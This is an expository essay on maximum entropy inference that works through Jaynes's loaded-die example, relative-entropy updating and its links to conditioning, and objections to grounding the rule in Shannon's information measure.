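# Maximum entropy inference: the information-theoretic case for it and the objections

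## The problem and the rule

Maximum entropy inference is a rule for choosing probabilities when the evidence fixes only some of their features, such as an average. Many probability distributions usually fit such evidence. The rule selects the one with the greatest Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For someone who already holds a distribution, it selects the fitting one that departs least from it. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the rule in 1957, and it is now routine in physics and statistics, but its standing is still disputed. Williamson (2024), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, treats it as a principle of inference that must be generalised before it can be used in first-order logic. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2006), in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, regards it as a shortcut that gives good approximations in special circumstances but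 has no general authority.

The usual test case is a loaded-die problem that Jaynes posed in lectures at Brandeis University in 1962. A die has averaged 4.5 spots over a number of tosses, where a fair die would average about 3.5, and nothing else is known about it. What probability should each face have on the next toss? Turning an average over past tosses into a statement about probabilities requires a separate step, the constraint rule, which has its own critics. *Uncertain Reasoning using Maximum Entropy Inference* (Hunter 2013) avoids this step by leaving out the tosses. In its version, someone who thought the die fair learns that the expected number of spots is 4.5 and must decide what probability to give each face.

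Some vocabulary first. A credence is a degree of belief, represented as a probability. The distribution held before the evidence comes in is the prior, and the one held afterwards is the posterior. Here the prior gives each face 1/6. The expected value of a quantity is its average weighted by the credences, so for the prior it is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/6 = 3.5. A constraint is a condition that the evidence puts on the posterior. In this case, writing p(i) for the credence in face i, the constraint is

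1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5) + 6·p(6) = 4.5.

The axioms of probability require that no credence is negative and that the six sum to 1. Together with the constraint on the mean, this gives two equations in six unknowns, and infinitely many distributions satisfy both. One puts 0.5 on 4 and 0.5 on 5. Another puts 0.3 on 1 and 0.7 on 6, which makes the middle faces impossible. The axioms don't favour any of these distributions over another, although most people would find both examples strange things to believe given only a mean.

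### Entropy and relative entropy

To choose among the candidates, MaxEnt (the short name for the rule in its basic form) ranks them by Shannon entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p(i) log p(i),

where the sum runs over the possibilities and a possibility with probability zero contributes nothing. The quantity −log p(i) is large when p(i) is small, so it serves as a measure of how surprising outcome i would be, and H is the surprise one expects on average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit. A fair coin has entropy log 2 = 0.693 nats, or one bit. A coin with credence 0.9 in heads has 0.325 nats, and a coin certain to land heads has zero. For a fixed list of possibilities the uniform distribution has the greatest entropy of all, which for six faces is log 6 = 1.792 nats.

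Several distributions have mean 4.5. Jaynes considered a linear one, which gives face i the credence (12i − 7)/210, and huijzer.xyz's *maximum entropy* compares it with some of the others.

| Distribution with mean 4.5 | Credences for faces 1 to 6 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Only 1 and 6 | 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.7 | 0.611 |
| Only 4 and 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.693 |
| 3 to 6 equally | 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 |
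| Half on 6, the rest equal | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | 1.498 |
| Straight line | 0.024, 0.081, 0.138, 0.195, 0.252, 0.310 | 1.595 |
| MaxEnt solution | 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240, 0.347 | 1.614 |

The straight-line distribution has entropy within 0.02 nats of the maximum, even though it gives face 1 less than half the credence that the MaxEnt solution does. Entropy is flat near its maximum, so distributions with nearly the same entropy can give a particular face very different credences. The straight line also fails as a general method, because for any mean above about 4.67 it would give face 1 a negative credence.

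The second measure compares two distributions. The relative entropy of q with respect to p is

D(q,p) = Σ q(i) log(q(i)/p(i)).

It is zero when q and p are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if p assigns zero probability to something to which q assigns positive probability. For someone who moves from credence 0.5 in heads to 0.9, it is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats. For the move from 0.9 back to 0.5, it is 0.511 nats, so the order of the arguments matters and the quantity is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Statisticians mostly call it Kullback–Leibler divergence, and older papers often call it cross-entropy.

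### Solving the die

The problem is to maximise H(p) subject to two conditions, that the credences sum to 1 and that their mean is 4.5. The standard tool is the method of Lagrange multipliers: attach an unknown multiplier to each condition, add both to the quantity being maximised, and look for the point where the total stops changing. Here the total is

−Σ p(i) log p(i) + α(Σ p(i) − 1) + λ(Σ i·p(i) − 4.5).

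Differentiating with respect to a single p(i) and setting the result to zero gives

−log p(i) − 1 + α + λi = 0, so p(i) = exp(α − 1)·exp(λi).

The first factor is the same for every face, and its only job is to make the credences sum to 1. Hence p(i) is proportional to exp(λi), or written out,

p(i) = exp(λi)/Z, with Z = exp(λ) + exp(2λ) + … + exp(6λ).

Each additional spot multiplies the credence by the same factor, x = exp(λ). If λ is zero the distribution is uniform and the mean is 3.5, and a positive λ tilts it towards the high faces. Putting the formula into the mean constraint leaves one equation in x:

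3x⁵ + x⁴ − x³ − 3x² − 5x − 7 = 0.

The signs of the coefficients change only once, so there is exactly one positive root. It is x = 1.449, which corresponds to the λ = 0.37105 in Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables*. The resulting credences are

0.05435, 0.07877, 0.11416, 0.16545, 0.23977, 0.34749.

These probabilities have an entropy of about 1.614 nats, compared with 1.792 for the uniform distribution, so learning the mean reduces the uncertainty by 0.178 nats. The six is more than six times as probable as the one, but every face still has a nonzero probability.

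Setting derivatives to zero finds a stationary point, which need not be a maximum. Strimmer (2026), in *From Physics to Statistics*, closes the gap with a short argument that needs no calculus. Let p be the solution above and q any other distribution with mean 4.5. Because log p(i) = λi − log Z is a straight-line function of i, its average depends only on the mean, so it comes out the same under q as under p, namely 4.5λ − log Z. Substituting this into the definition of relative entropy gives

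D(q,p) = H(p) − H(q).

Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when q = p, so every rival has lower entropy than p, by exactly D(q,p). For the distribution confined to 4 and 5, for example, the difference in entropy and D(q,p) are both 0.920 nats.

Other constraints give solutions of the same form. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes 1968) considers an impurity atom that may sit at any of n sites in a crystal. X-ray experiments have shown a mild preference for certain sites, expressed as an average value of 0.3 for cos(kx), where x is the atom's position and k is a known constant. The solution makes the credence in each site proportional to exp(λ cos(kx)), with λ = 0.63. When several expected values are given, the exponent is a sum with one multiplier for each. A redundant constraint receives a multiplier of zero, so adding the constraint that face 6 has credence 0.34749 would not change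 the solution for the loaded die. If the constraints contradict each other, there is no solution, and Jaynes thought this was correct.

Jaynes required evidence to be "testable" before it could serve as a constraint, meaning that there must be a procedure for determining whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. "The mean is 4.5" is testable, and so is "there is at least a 90 per cent probability that the quantity exceeds 10". His example of untestable evidence is that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that some quantity might be greater than 100. This may well be relevant if Jones is a shrewd judge, but it does not rule any distribution in or out.

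### Starting from a prior

MaxEnt as described so far has no explicit prior. The general rule, minimum relative entropy updating, includes one. Of the distributions q that satisfy the constraints, it selects the one with the smallest D(q,p), where p is now the prior. With a mean constraint on a die, the solution is again an exponential tilt, but of the prior, so q(i) is proportional to p(i)·exp(λi).

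If the prior is uniform over the six faces, every p(i) is 1/6, and

D(q,p) = Σ q(i) log(6q(i)) = log 6 − H(q).

Since log 6 is a constant, making D as small as possible is the same as making H as large as possible, and minimum relative entropy updating becomes MaxEnt. The dependence on the prior is easy to miss in this special case. Suppose instead that someone already suspected the die of favouring sixes and began with credence 0.5 in 6 and 0.1 in each other face. The mean of that prior is already 4.5. The new information asks for no change, and the posterior is the prior, with 0.5 on the six where MaxEnt has 0.347. Someone who began with 0.5 on the one and 0.1 on each other face has to move a long way, and ends with about 0.123 on the one and 0.400 on the six. All three people have obeyed the same rule on the same evidence. (What counts as the uniform prior also depends on how one lists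 the possibilities.)

Hunter's statement of the rule is missing a minus sign. He prints relative entropy as Σ post(i) log(post(i)/prior(i)) and says to choose the posterior that maximises it, but the rest of his paper makes clear that he meant to minimise this quantity or, equivalently, maximise its negative. With a fair-die prior, following the printed rule would mean choosing the least spread-out distribution available, which puts 7/8 of the credence on the five, 1/8 on the one and none on the other faces.

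He also slightly overstates the case when he says that a unique answer exists for any consistent set of constraints. On a finite space, a unique answer exists when the permitted distributions form a closed and convex set (convex means that any mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted) and at least one of them has finite relative entropy to the prior. Fixing an expected value always produces a closed and convex set. But a constraint such as "the credence in heads must be either 0.2 or 0.8" does not, and for someone who started at 0.5, both options have the same relative entropy to the prior.

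### Two familiar special cases

Conditioning is the standard Bayesian way to update. When one learns for certain that an event E occurred, the new credence in any proposition A is the old credence in A given E. For example, someone who learns that a fair die landed on an even number then assigns probability 1/3 to each of 2, 4 and 6.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey generalised this to evidence that falls short of certainty. Suppose one glimpses the die in poor light and comes away 80 per cent confident that the number is even. Odd and even form a partition, a division of the possibilities into cells of which exactly one is true. The glimpse changes the credences of the cells and says nothing about the proportions inside them, so Jeffrey conditioning leaves those proportions alone. The 0.8 spreads equally over 2, 4 and 6, giving each 0.267, and the remaining 0.2 gives 0.067 to each odd face.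 In general, with cells S₁, S₂ and so on,

new P(A) = Σ new P(Sⱼ) · old P(A given Sⱼ).

When one cell receives credence 1 this is plain conditioning.

Conditioning and Jeffrey conditioning are both special cases of minimum relative entropy updating. The credence in an event is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not, so "the credence in even is 1" and "the credence in even is 0.8" are constraints of the same type as "the mean is 4.5". Minimising relative entropy to the prior under the first constraint gives conditioning, and under the second gives Jeffrey conditioning.

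Neither conditioning nor Jeffrey conditioning applies to the loaded die. Learning that the mean is 4.5 is not equivalent to learning that the toss landed in some particular set of faces, and the mean alone does not fix new credences for the cells of any partition. Stefan Lukits, who defends the rule, finds it attractive because it still gives a unique answer when the evidence comes in a form that neither method can handle.

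### A theory of change, not of consistency

Hunter wrote his paper when MaxEnt was competing for attention with several other schemes for reasoning under uncertainty, and he thought many of the comparisons were confused. A theory of uncertain belief has a static part, which covers what sets of beliefs are consistent at one time, and a dynamic part, which covers how beliefs should change when information arrives.

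If someone gives each face of the die a probability of 1/6, what credence to give "one or two" is a static question, and the probability axioms imply that it is 1/3. If the person then learns that the expected value is 4.5, the axioms don't determine the new credence, because many probability distributions have that mean. MaxEnt selects one of them, which gives "one or two" a probability of 0.133.

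On Hunter's view, maximum entropy belongs wholly to the dynamic part, and relative entropy is the basic notion. MaxEnt returns the uniform distribution when no constraint is applied, but Hunter argues that this does not create a prior out of nothing, because the uniform distribution was already the prior in the relative entropy formula. Jaynes's 1968 paper, by contrast, offers maximum entropy as a way to assign priors from limited information. Hunter can point to Jaynes's own treatment of continuous quantities, where the entropy formula needs a measure representing complete ignorance that the maximum entropy principle does not provide. On Hunter's view, a defender of maximum entropy must therefore justify the starting distribution separately.

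The distinction between static rules and updating rules also applies to rival systems. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, attached "certainty factors" to its hypotheses, and fuzzy logic attaches degrees of possibility or truth to statements. The distinctive rules of both give a conjunction the lower of its parts' values and a disjunction the higher. These rules are static, and they compete with probability theory. If "the toss is even" and "the toss is odd" each have the value 0.5, the minimum rule gives their conjunction 0.5, while probability theory gives it zero. Hunter finds that MYCIN's updating is close to the rule he defends. When the evidence is certain, it reduces to conditioning. When the evidence is uncertain, it multiplies the certainty factor of the hypothesis by that of the evidence, which gives roughly the maximum entropy result.

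So someone who accepts maximum entropy normally also accepts probability theory, as the static half of the package. Hunter justifies that half with an argument from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who scored credences by squared error, comparing each with 1 if the proposition turns out true and with 0 if it turns out false. Credences of 0.5 in even and 0.6 in odd break the probability axioms, since they sum to 1.1. Their penalty is 0.61 if the toss is even and 0.41 if it is odd. Credences of 0.45 and 0.55 have lower penalties in both cases, 0.605 and 0.405. De Finetti showed that whenever a set of credences breaks the axioms, some other set has a lower penalty however things turn out. The argument concerns beliefs at a single time, so it does not support any particular way of revising them.

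### Where the rule came from

MaxEnt's oldest ancestor is the principle of insufficient reason, also called the principle of indifference. Pierre-Simon Laplace, quoted in Shackel and Rowbottom's *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2019), described the theory of chance as reducing events to "a certain number of cases equally possible" and counting the favourable ones. MaxEnt agrees with this when the only constraint is a list of possibilities, and it still gives an answer when there are further constraints. The formulas came from physics. According to Strimmer, Ludwig Boltzmann derived the expression for entropy in 1877 by counting arrangements of particles, and the version with a prior in 1878. Boltzmann fixed the actual value of a quantity such as the total energy and treated all compatible microscopic states as equally probable. In 1902, J. Willard Gibbs fixed only the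 average value and looked for the distribution that minimised the average logarithm of the probability, which is equivalent to maximising entropy. Shalizi notes that for very large systems the two procedures give nearly the same entropy, and that Gibbs's is much easier to calculate with. Jaynes complained that Gibbs never explained why he minimised that particular function.

Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, arrived at the same expression while studying messages sent over noisy channels, and proved that it is the only measure of uncertainty that meets a few simple requirements. Jaynes read this work as a graduate student in statistical mechanics. According to Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, he called it in 1956 the most important work by any scientist since the discovery of the Dirac equation. Shannon published a note the same year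 urging restraint in applying information theory to other fields. Jaynes still argued in 1957 that Gibbs's method was one instance of a general rule of inference, and that Shannon's theorem supplied the missing reason for maximising entropy. The version with an explicit prior entered statistics separately. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler published their work on relative entropy in 1951, and Kullback's 1959 book *Information Theory and Statistics* made minimising it a principle of inference.

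## The argument from least information

Jaynes wanted to maximise entropy because he took Shannon to have shown that it measures missing information. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, his paper of 1957, he described the MaxEnt distribution as the least biased one available and as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Hunter spells out the reasoning behind this phrase. In numbered steps it is:

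1. When the evidence puts a constraint on one's credences, one should adopt the least biased of the distributions that satisfy it.
2. The least biased distribution is the one that contains the least information.
3. Entropy measures information negatively: the greater the entropy of a distribution, the less information it contains.
4. Exactly one of the distributions that satisfy the constraint has the greatest entropy.

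Therefore one should adopt that distribution, which is the one MaxEnt selects.

Hunter calls a distribution "least biased" if it goes beyond the given information as little as possible. Any distribution that satisfies a constraint contains at least as much information as the constraint does. For the loaded die, we can measure the information in a distribution as log 6 − H(p), the amount by which its entropy falls short of the uniform distribution's. The MaxEnt solution contains 0.178 nats, and the distribution that divides all the credence equally between 4 and 5 contains 1.099. Someone who learned only the mean and adopted the second distribution would be acting on 0.920 nats of information that nobody had supplied. The excess for the straight-line distribution is only 0.018 nats.

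Premise 4 is a mathematical result that holds for any consistent constraint on an expected value. Premise 1 is a norm. Ariel Caticha (2008), in *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics*, traces it to an ethical principle of intellectual honesty, that one should not assume information one does not have. Jaynes held that the MaxEnt estimates are the best anyone could have made from the information available, whether or not they agree with the facts, which makes the argument hard to refute by experiment. On this view, if the loaded die later shows frequencies far from the MaxEnt credences, the person who held those credences reasoned well from too little evidence.

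The same premise assumes that one should choose a single distribution. One could instead keep every distribution with mean 4.5. The credence in "one or two" would then range from 0 to 0.375, where MaxEnt gives 0.133. Keeping them all is more noncommittal than choosing any single distribution, so Jaynes's phrase fits MaxEnt only if one has already decided to choose one.

### Shannon's theorem

A theorem in Shannon's 1948 paper supports premise 3. Shannon looked for a function H of the probabilities of a set of possible events that would measure how uncertain the outcome is. He thought it reasonable to require three things of H. It should be continuous, so that a tiny change in the probabilities never makes it jump. When there are n equally likely outcomes, H should increase with n. And if one breaks a choice into two successive choices, the H of the whole should equal the H of the first choice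 plus the H of the second, weighted by the probability of having to make the second. Shannon proved that the only functions that meet all three requirements have the form −K Σ p(i) log p(i), where K is a positive constant that fixes the unit.

The last requirement, known as grouping, is the least obvious, and Shannon illustrated it with three outcomes of probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One could learn the outcome in a single step. Or one could first learn whether it is the first outcome or one of the other two, which is an even chance, and then, if it is one of the others, learn which. Given that it is one of the others, their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, and this second step is necessary only half the time. Grouping therefore requires

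H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3).

With Shannon's formula in nats, the left side is 1.011 and the right side is 0.693 + ½ × 0.637 = 1.011. The equality fails for another possible measure of uncertainty, 1 − Σ p(i)², which is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give different outcomes. This measure is also continuous and increases with the number of equally likely options, but it gives 0.611 on the left and 0.722 on the right.

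To see where the logarithm comes from, write F(n) for the H of n equally likely outcomes. Divide mn equally likely outcomes into n groups of m. One can find the outcome by first finding its group and then finding it within the group, so grouping requires

F(mn) = F(n) + F(m).

The logarithm satisfies this equation, but so do many other functions, because F can take any values on the primes and the equation then fixes the rest. The requirement that F increase with n eliminates these other functions. Caticha gives an argument from Jaynes that compares powers. For example, 3⁵ = 243 is less than 2⁸ = 256, so 5F(3) is less than 8F(2), and F(3) is less than 1.6 times F(2). But 3¹² = 531,441 is more than 2¹⁹ = 524,288, so F(3) is more than 1.583 times F(2). Higher powers narrow the range around log 3 / log 2 ≈ 1.585 as much as one likes. The same reasoning works for any two whole numbers above 1,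 which leaves F(n) = K log n.

Unequal probabilities then come from grouping equal ones. Sort six equally likely outcomes into groups of three, two and one. The groups have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and grouping gives

log 6 = H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + ½ log 3 + ⅓ log 2 + ⅙ log 1.

Solving for H gives 1.011 nats again, which agrees with −Σ p log p. The same construction works for any probabilities that are fractions, and continuity extends the formula to all other probabilities.

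How much this supports premise 3 depends on the case for grouping. Caticha motivates grouping by arguing that the total amount of missing information should not depend on whether one gets it all at once or in instalments. This is plausible but weaker than what Shannon required. The rival measure 1 − Σ p² also gives the same total by either path if one weights the second step by the square of its probability: 0.5 + ¼ × 0.444 = 0.611. The rival is excluded by the decision to weight the second step by its probability and not by some other function of it. *On Shannon-Jaynes Entropy and Fisher Information* (2007) objects more generally that neither Shannon nor the mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin, who later gave his own version of the theorem, showed this property to be absolutely necessary. Caticha also finds it much less compelling than the other two requirements.

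The theorem does not justify starting from equal probabilities either. H takes only the probabilities as input, so swapping the credences of two faces leaves it unchanged. If such a measure has a unique maximum among all the distributions on a list of possibilities, the maximum must be the uniform distribution, since otherwise swapping two unequal credences would produce a second maximum. Caticha doubts the occasional claim that MaxEnt proves Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, because Shannon's requirements already give the uniform distribution its special status.

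Shannon wrote that the theorem was "in no way necessary for the present theory". He gave it mainly to make his definitions plausible, and said that their real justification would lie in their implications. Those implications are impressive in communication engineering. Suppose a source emits 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1, so that its entropy is 0.469 bits per digit. A message of 1,000 digits will almost always contain roughly 900 zeros, and there are roughly 2⁴⁶⁹ such messages of appreciable probability, so about 469 binary digits are enough to identify the one that occurred. Caticha, who reports that Jaynes took a similar view of the axioms, thinks it concedes too much. He argues that the axioms give entropy its meaning, and that nobody disputes the equations, only what they mean and how to use them.

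### Two senses of "information"

The argument is valid only if "information" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. Premise 2 sounds right in ordinary language, because an unbiased person doesn't claim to know more than he does, but premise 3 is about a mathematical quantity. Hunter points out that one cannot minimise just any function, call its value "information", and expect the result to be unbiased. He takes the worry seriously because some leading information theorists have denied that the mathematical definition captures the ordinary idea.

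Shannon had set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. Weaver (1949), whose article in *Scientific American* introduced the theory to a wide public, warned readers that a meaningful message and pure nonsense could contain equal amounts of information. Hunter quotes Richard Hamming, the mathematician who invented error-correcting codes, who asked which book contains the most information, given a fixed size of page and type and a fixed alphabet. By the mathematical definition, it is a book with every character chosen at random, because each one is a complete surprise. With 26 letters and a space, random text has an entropy of 4.75 bits per character, and Shannon estimated that ordinary English has about half that. A random book would therefore contain about twice as much "information" as an English encyclopaedia of the same length. Hunter also quotes the engineer Norman Abramson,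 who thought that Shannon's paper deals with "the carriers of information--symbols--and not with information itself".

Hunter's reply is that both men overlooked something in the definition. Information is always relative to a space of possibilities, and a book involves two of them. Let B be the space of possible texts, and let W be the space of possible states of the part of the world that the reader cares about. Before reading, the reader's uncertainty about the world is H(W). The uncertainty that remains, on average, after reading is the conditional entropy

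H(W|B) = Σ p(w,b) log(1/p(w|b)),

where p(w,b) is the probability that the world is in state w and the text is b, p(w|b) is the probability of w given b, and the sum runs over all pairs. The information that the text carries about the world is the difference:

I(W;B) = H(W) − H(W|B).

Replacing W with B in I(W;B) gives I(B;B), the information that the text carries about itself. Someone who has read the text has no uncertainty left about which text it is, so I(B;B) = H(B). Hamming's random book has the greatest possible I(B;B), but when people call a book informative, they normally mean that it has a high I(W;B).

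Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely tomorrow, so the entropy of the weather, H(W), is 1 bit. A string B of ten random letters has an entropy of 10 × log₂ 26 = 47.0 bits. But the probability of rain is still 1/2 whatever the letters are, so H(W|B) is also 1 bit and the string gives no information about the weather. A one-word forecast, "rain" or "dry", from a forecaster who is always right has an entropy of only 1 bit, but it removes all the uncertainty about the weather.

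| Text | About itself, I(B;B) | About the weather, I(W;B) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random letters | 47.0 bits | 0 bits |
| "Rain" or "dry", always right | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| "Rain" or "dry", right nine times in ten | 1 bit | 0.531 bits |
| "Rain" or "dry", always wrong | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The always-wrong forecaster scores as well as the always-right one, since a listener who knows about the errors can reverse the report. In each row the same formula gives both numbers, and only the space of possibilities changes. I think Hunter is right that this resolves Hamming's example. It also answers Abramson, because the formula doesn't require the possibilities to be symbols. In the die problem they are the six faces, which are what one wants information about.

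However, I(W;B) is an average over all the texts one might receive, while premise 3 is about the information in the particular distribution one ends up with. Caticha gives an example in which learning something raises the entropy. He normally keeps his keys in his pocket, so his credences about where they are have low entropy. One day he finds the pocket empty. He now knows more than before, but the entropy has gone up because the keys could be almost anywhere. Suppose the pocket has credence 0.9 and each of twenty other places has 0.005, so that the entropy is 0.625 nats. Once he has ruled out the pocket, each of the other places has credence 0.05 and the entropy is 2.996 nats. Checking the pocket still reduces the entropy on average, from 0.625 to 0.300 nats, because nine times out of ten he finds the keys.

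So a high entropy does not always mean having little information in the ordinary sense. A defender of the argument can respond by measuring information from the prior. The relative entropy of the new credences to the old ones is log 10 = 2.303 nats, which is also the surprise of finding the pocket empty. Premise 3 would then be that the information a new distribution adds is its relative entropy to the old one. This fits Hunter's view that relative entropy is the basic notion, and it gives MaxEnt again when the prior is uniform. But Shannon's theorem no longer supports the premise, since it concerns functions of one distribution and relative entropy compares two. Caticha thinks that reading relative entropy as an amount of information gained runs into the same conceptual difficulties as the original.

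### From one event to a whole distribution

Besides answering Hamming and Abramson, Hunter offers a positive argument that the mathematical definition is the ordinary one. It begins with single events. If two events are independent, the information that one gains by learning that both occurred should be the sum of what one gains by learning of each separately. Assume also that the information in an event depends only on its probability. The probability that two independent events both occur is the product of their probabilities, so the information function I must satisfy

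I(xy) = I(x) + I(y).

The only continuous functions of probability that add over independent events are multiples of the logarithm. Since log x is negative for probabilities below 1, the minus sign in I(x) = −log x makes the information positive. For example, learning that a fair coin landed heads gives 0.693 nats, learning that a fair die showed a six gives 1.792, and learning both gives −log(1/12) = 2.485, which is the sum. With 1 − x instead, the two events would give 0.5 and 0.833, which sum to 1.333, but the pair would give 0.917.

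Caticha doubts even this step. Consider a question whose answer is "yes" with probability 0.001. The formula assigns 9.97 bits to the answer "yes", but a single binary digit is enough to communicate it. He concludes that −log p measures how surprising an answer is, not how much information it conveys. I don't find this decisive, because using one digit per answer is wasteful when nearly all the answers are "no". The entropy is only 0.0114 bits per answer, and a code that comes close to this over a long run of answers has to use around ten bits for each "yes".

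The step from single events to a whole distribution is weaker. Hunter averages the values of −log p(i), weighting each by its probability, to get the standard formula for entropy, but he gives no argument for averaging in this way. One could instead take the weighted average of the probabilities p(i) themselves, and then its negative logarithm. This gives −log Σ p(i)², the Rényi entropy of order 2. Like Shannon's entropy, it equals log n for n equally likely outcomes and is additive, meaning that the value for two independent systems is the sum of their separate values. Additivity therefore does not determine which average to use.

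The choice of average changes the result for the die. With a mean of 4.5, the distribution that minimises Σ p², and so maximises −log Σ p², is Jaynes's straight line. Its order-2 entropy is 1.497 nats, against 1.479 for the MaxEnt solution, which has the higher Shannon entropy. Someone who accepted everything Hunter says about single events but averaged differently would give face 1 a credence of 0.024 instead of 0.054. There are reasons to dislike this rule, though Hunter's argument contains none of them. One is that for means above about 4.67 it gives face 1 a credence of exactly zero, although the evidence does not exclude that face.

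The ordinary average is the right one to use when quantities add up over many repetitions. Suppose that three outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and that one identifies the outcome by asking whether it was the first and, if not, whether it was the second. This takes one question half the time and two the other half, or 1.5 on average, and the Shannon entropy is 1.5 bits. A thousand repetitions would take about 1,500 questions. The order-2 entropy is 1.415 bits, which doesn't correspond to any such count. It is less clear why someone deciding how confident to be about a single toss must use the ordinary average. A defender might answer that people with credences evaluate every uncertain quantity by its expected value, and that surprise is one such quantity. This is a sensible view, but it is an extra premise. Shannon's grouping requirement contains the same premise in its weights,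 so the theorem cannot be used to support Hunter's argument here.

### Whether probability is enough

Hunter's argument also assumes that the information in an event depends only on its probability. The philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap considered this question in the early 1950s while trying to build a theory of semantic information, meaning the information in what a sentence states. They defined two measures using the sentence's logical probability, m, which is roughly the share of possible situations in which the sentence is true, on some chosen weighting. One measure is −log m. The other is the sentence's content, 1 − m, the share of possible situations it rules out.

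Content adds when two statements rule out different outcomes, and the logarithmic measure adds when the statements are independent. For a fair die, "it wasn't a one" and "it wasn't a two" each rule out one face and together rule out two, so it seems natural that the pair should contain the sum of what each contains. Content gives this result, 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, but the logarithmic measure gives 0.182 nats for each statement and 0.405 for both. For the independent statements "it was even" and "it was at most two", the logarithmic measure adds, 0.693 + 1.099 = 1.792, while content gives 1/2 and 2/3 separately and 5/6 for both. Each way of adding has some claim to be the ordinary one. Hunter's argument stipulates the second, that information must add over independent events.

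This can change the resulting distribution. The expected content of the outcome is Σ p(i)(1 − p(i)), which equals 1 − Σ p(i)². Maximising it with a mean of 4.5 gives the straight line, as maximising the order-2 Rényi entropy does. So someone could read "information" in an ordinary sense, take the ordinary average, follow premises 1 and 2 exactly, and still not arrive at MaxEnt.

Both of these measures depend on probability alone, but information in the everyday sense seems to involve truth and subject matter as well. Bar-Hillel and Carnap had to accept that a contradiction has the greatest content, because it rules out every situation, although we wouldn't ordinarily call it informative. Learning that a die has a mean of 4.5 is different news from learning that it has a mean of 2.5, but the MaxEnt distributions with these means contain the same amount of information, 0.178 nats. Hunter could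 fairly reply that his argument is about amounts, and that two things can be equal in amount and differ in every other way. Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, drops amounts altogether and defines information as whatever induces a change from one state of rational belief to another. On this definition the constraint itself is the information, and false information counts too as long as one accepts it.

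Measuring bias only by the amount of information puts some strain on premise 2, because bias in the ordinary sense usually has a particular direction. For the loaded die, the distribution that puts 0.5 on the six and 0.1 on each other face contains more information than the MaxEnt solution, 0.294 nats against 0.178. But it treats the first five faces alike, while MaxEnt makes the five about four times as probable as the one. Someone told only the mean might well ask why the one and the five should be treated so differently. The defender's answer is that the extra weight has to go somewhere, and that MaxEnt spreads the departure from uniformity over all the faces, while the rival concentrates it on a single face. That seems to me the better policy in this case. Still, the example shows that "least biased" does not simply mean "least total information", and that premise 2 is a substantive claim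 which one can reject without misunderstanding the words.

### Why maximise?

Even if entropy measures missing information in the ordinary sense and with the right average, a further argument is needed to get from a measure of uncertainty to a rule for forming beliefs. Caticha (2003), in *Relative Entropy and Inductive Inference*, considers this the real limitation of the approach, more serious than any doubt about the axioms. Shannon was analysing the capacity of communication channels and was not concerned with inference. *The Inference Framework* (2022) objects more sharply that Shannon built his entropy from axioms that "have nothing to do with updating beliefs".

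In Shannon's setting, the engineer knows the source's probabilities and calculates the entropy from them, whereas in the die problem we are trying to find the probabilities. Shannon did maximise entropy in one part of the 1948 paper, where he worked out how often a sender should use each symbol so that a telegraph-like channel would carry as much information as possible. The sender has a clear reason to do this, because more uncertainty about the next symbol means that each symbol carries more information on average. Someone forming an opinion about a die has no comparable reason to want more uncertainty.

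Suppose someone has credence 0.9 that a certain coin will land heads, based on long experience with it. A credence of 0.5 would have greater entropy, but that is no reason to adopt it. MaxEnt doesn't require the change either, provided the experience is included as a constraint. The norm against claiming unsupported information, not the entropy formula, explains why the constraint should be included and why one should maximise entropy over whatever the constraints leave open. Premises 1 and 2 therefore connect the measure to the rule. Shannon's theorem bears only on premise 3, so a critic can accept the theorem and still reject the conclusion.

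In his lectures, Caticha describes the route through Shannon as indirect, because one first finds a measure of uncertainty and then argues that maximising it is the only unbiased way to take in information. At each stage, someone can ask whether the quantity measured is uncertainty, ignorance or something else. He credits John Shore and Rodney Johnson's work of the 1980s with the idea of placing axioms directly on the updating procedure. Statistical decision theory justifies maximising entropy differently, as a way to protect a forecaster against the worst possible loss. Neither the axioms nor the decision-theoretic argument requires entropy to measure information in the ordinary sense.

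To explain why a rule of inference should maximise anything, Caticha relies on a suggestion by the physicist John Skilling. Skilling proposed choosing a posterior by ranking all the candidate distributions by preference, whatever makes one preferable to another, and taking the highest-ranked one that satisfies the constraints. Any reasonable ranking is transitive, meaning that if p is preferable to q and q to r, then p is preferable to r. We can represent such a ranking by giving each distribution a number, with higher numbers for preferable distributions, so choosing the best candidate means maximising that number. Caticha calls the number "entropy" and says that it needs no interpretation in terms of heat, disorder or information, because we only need to know how to use it.

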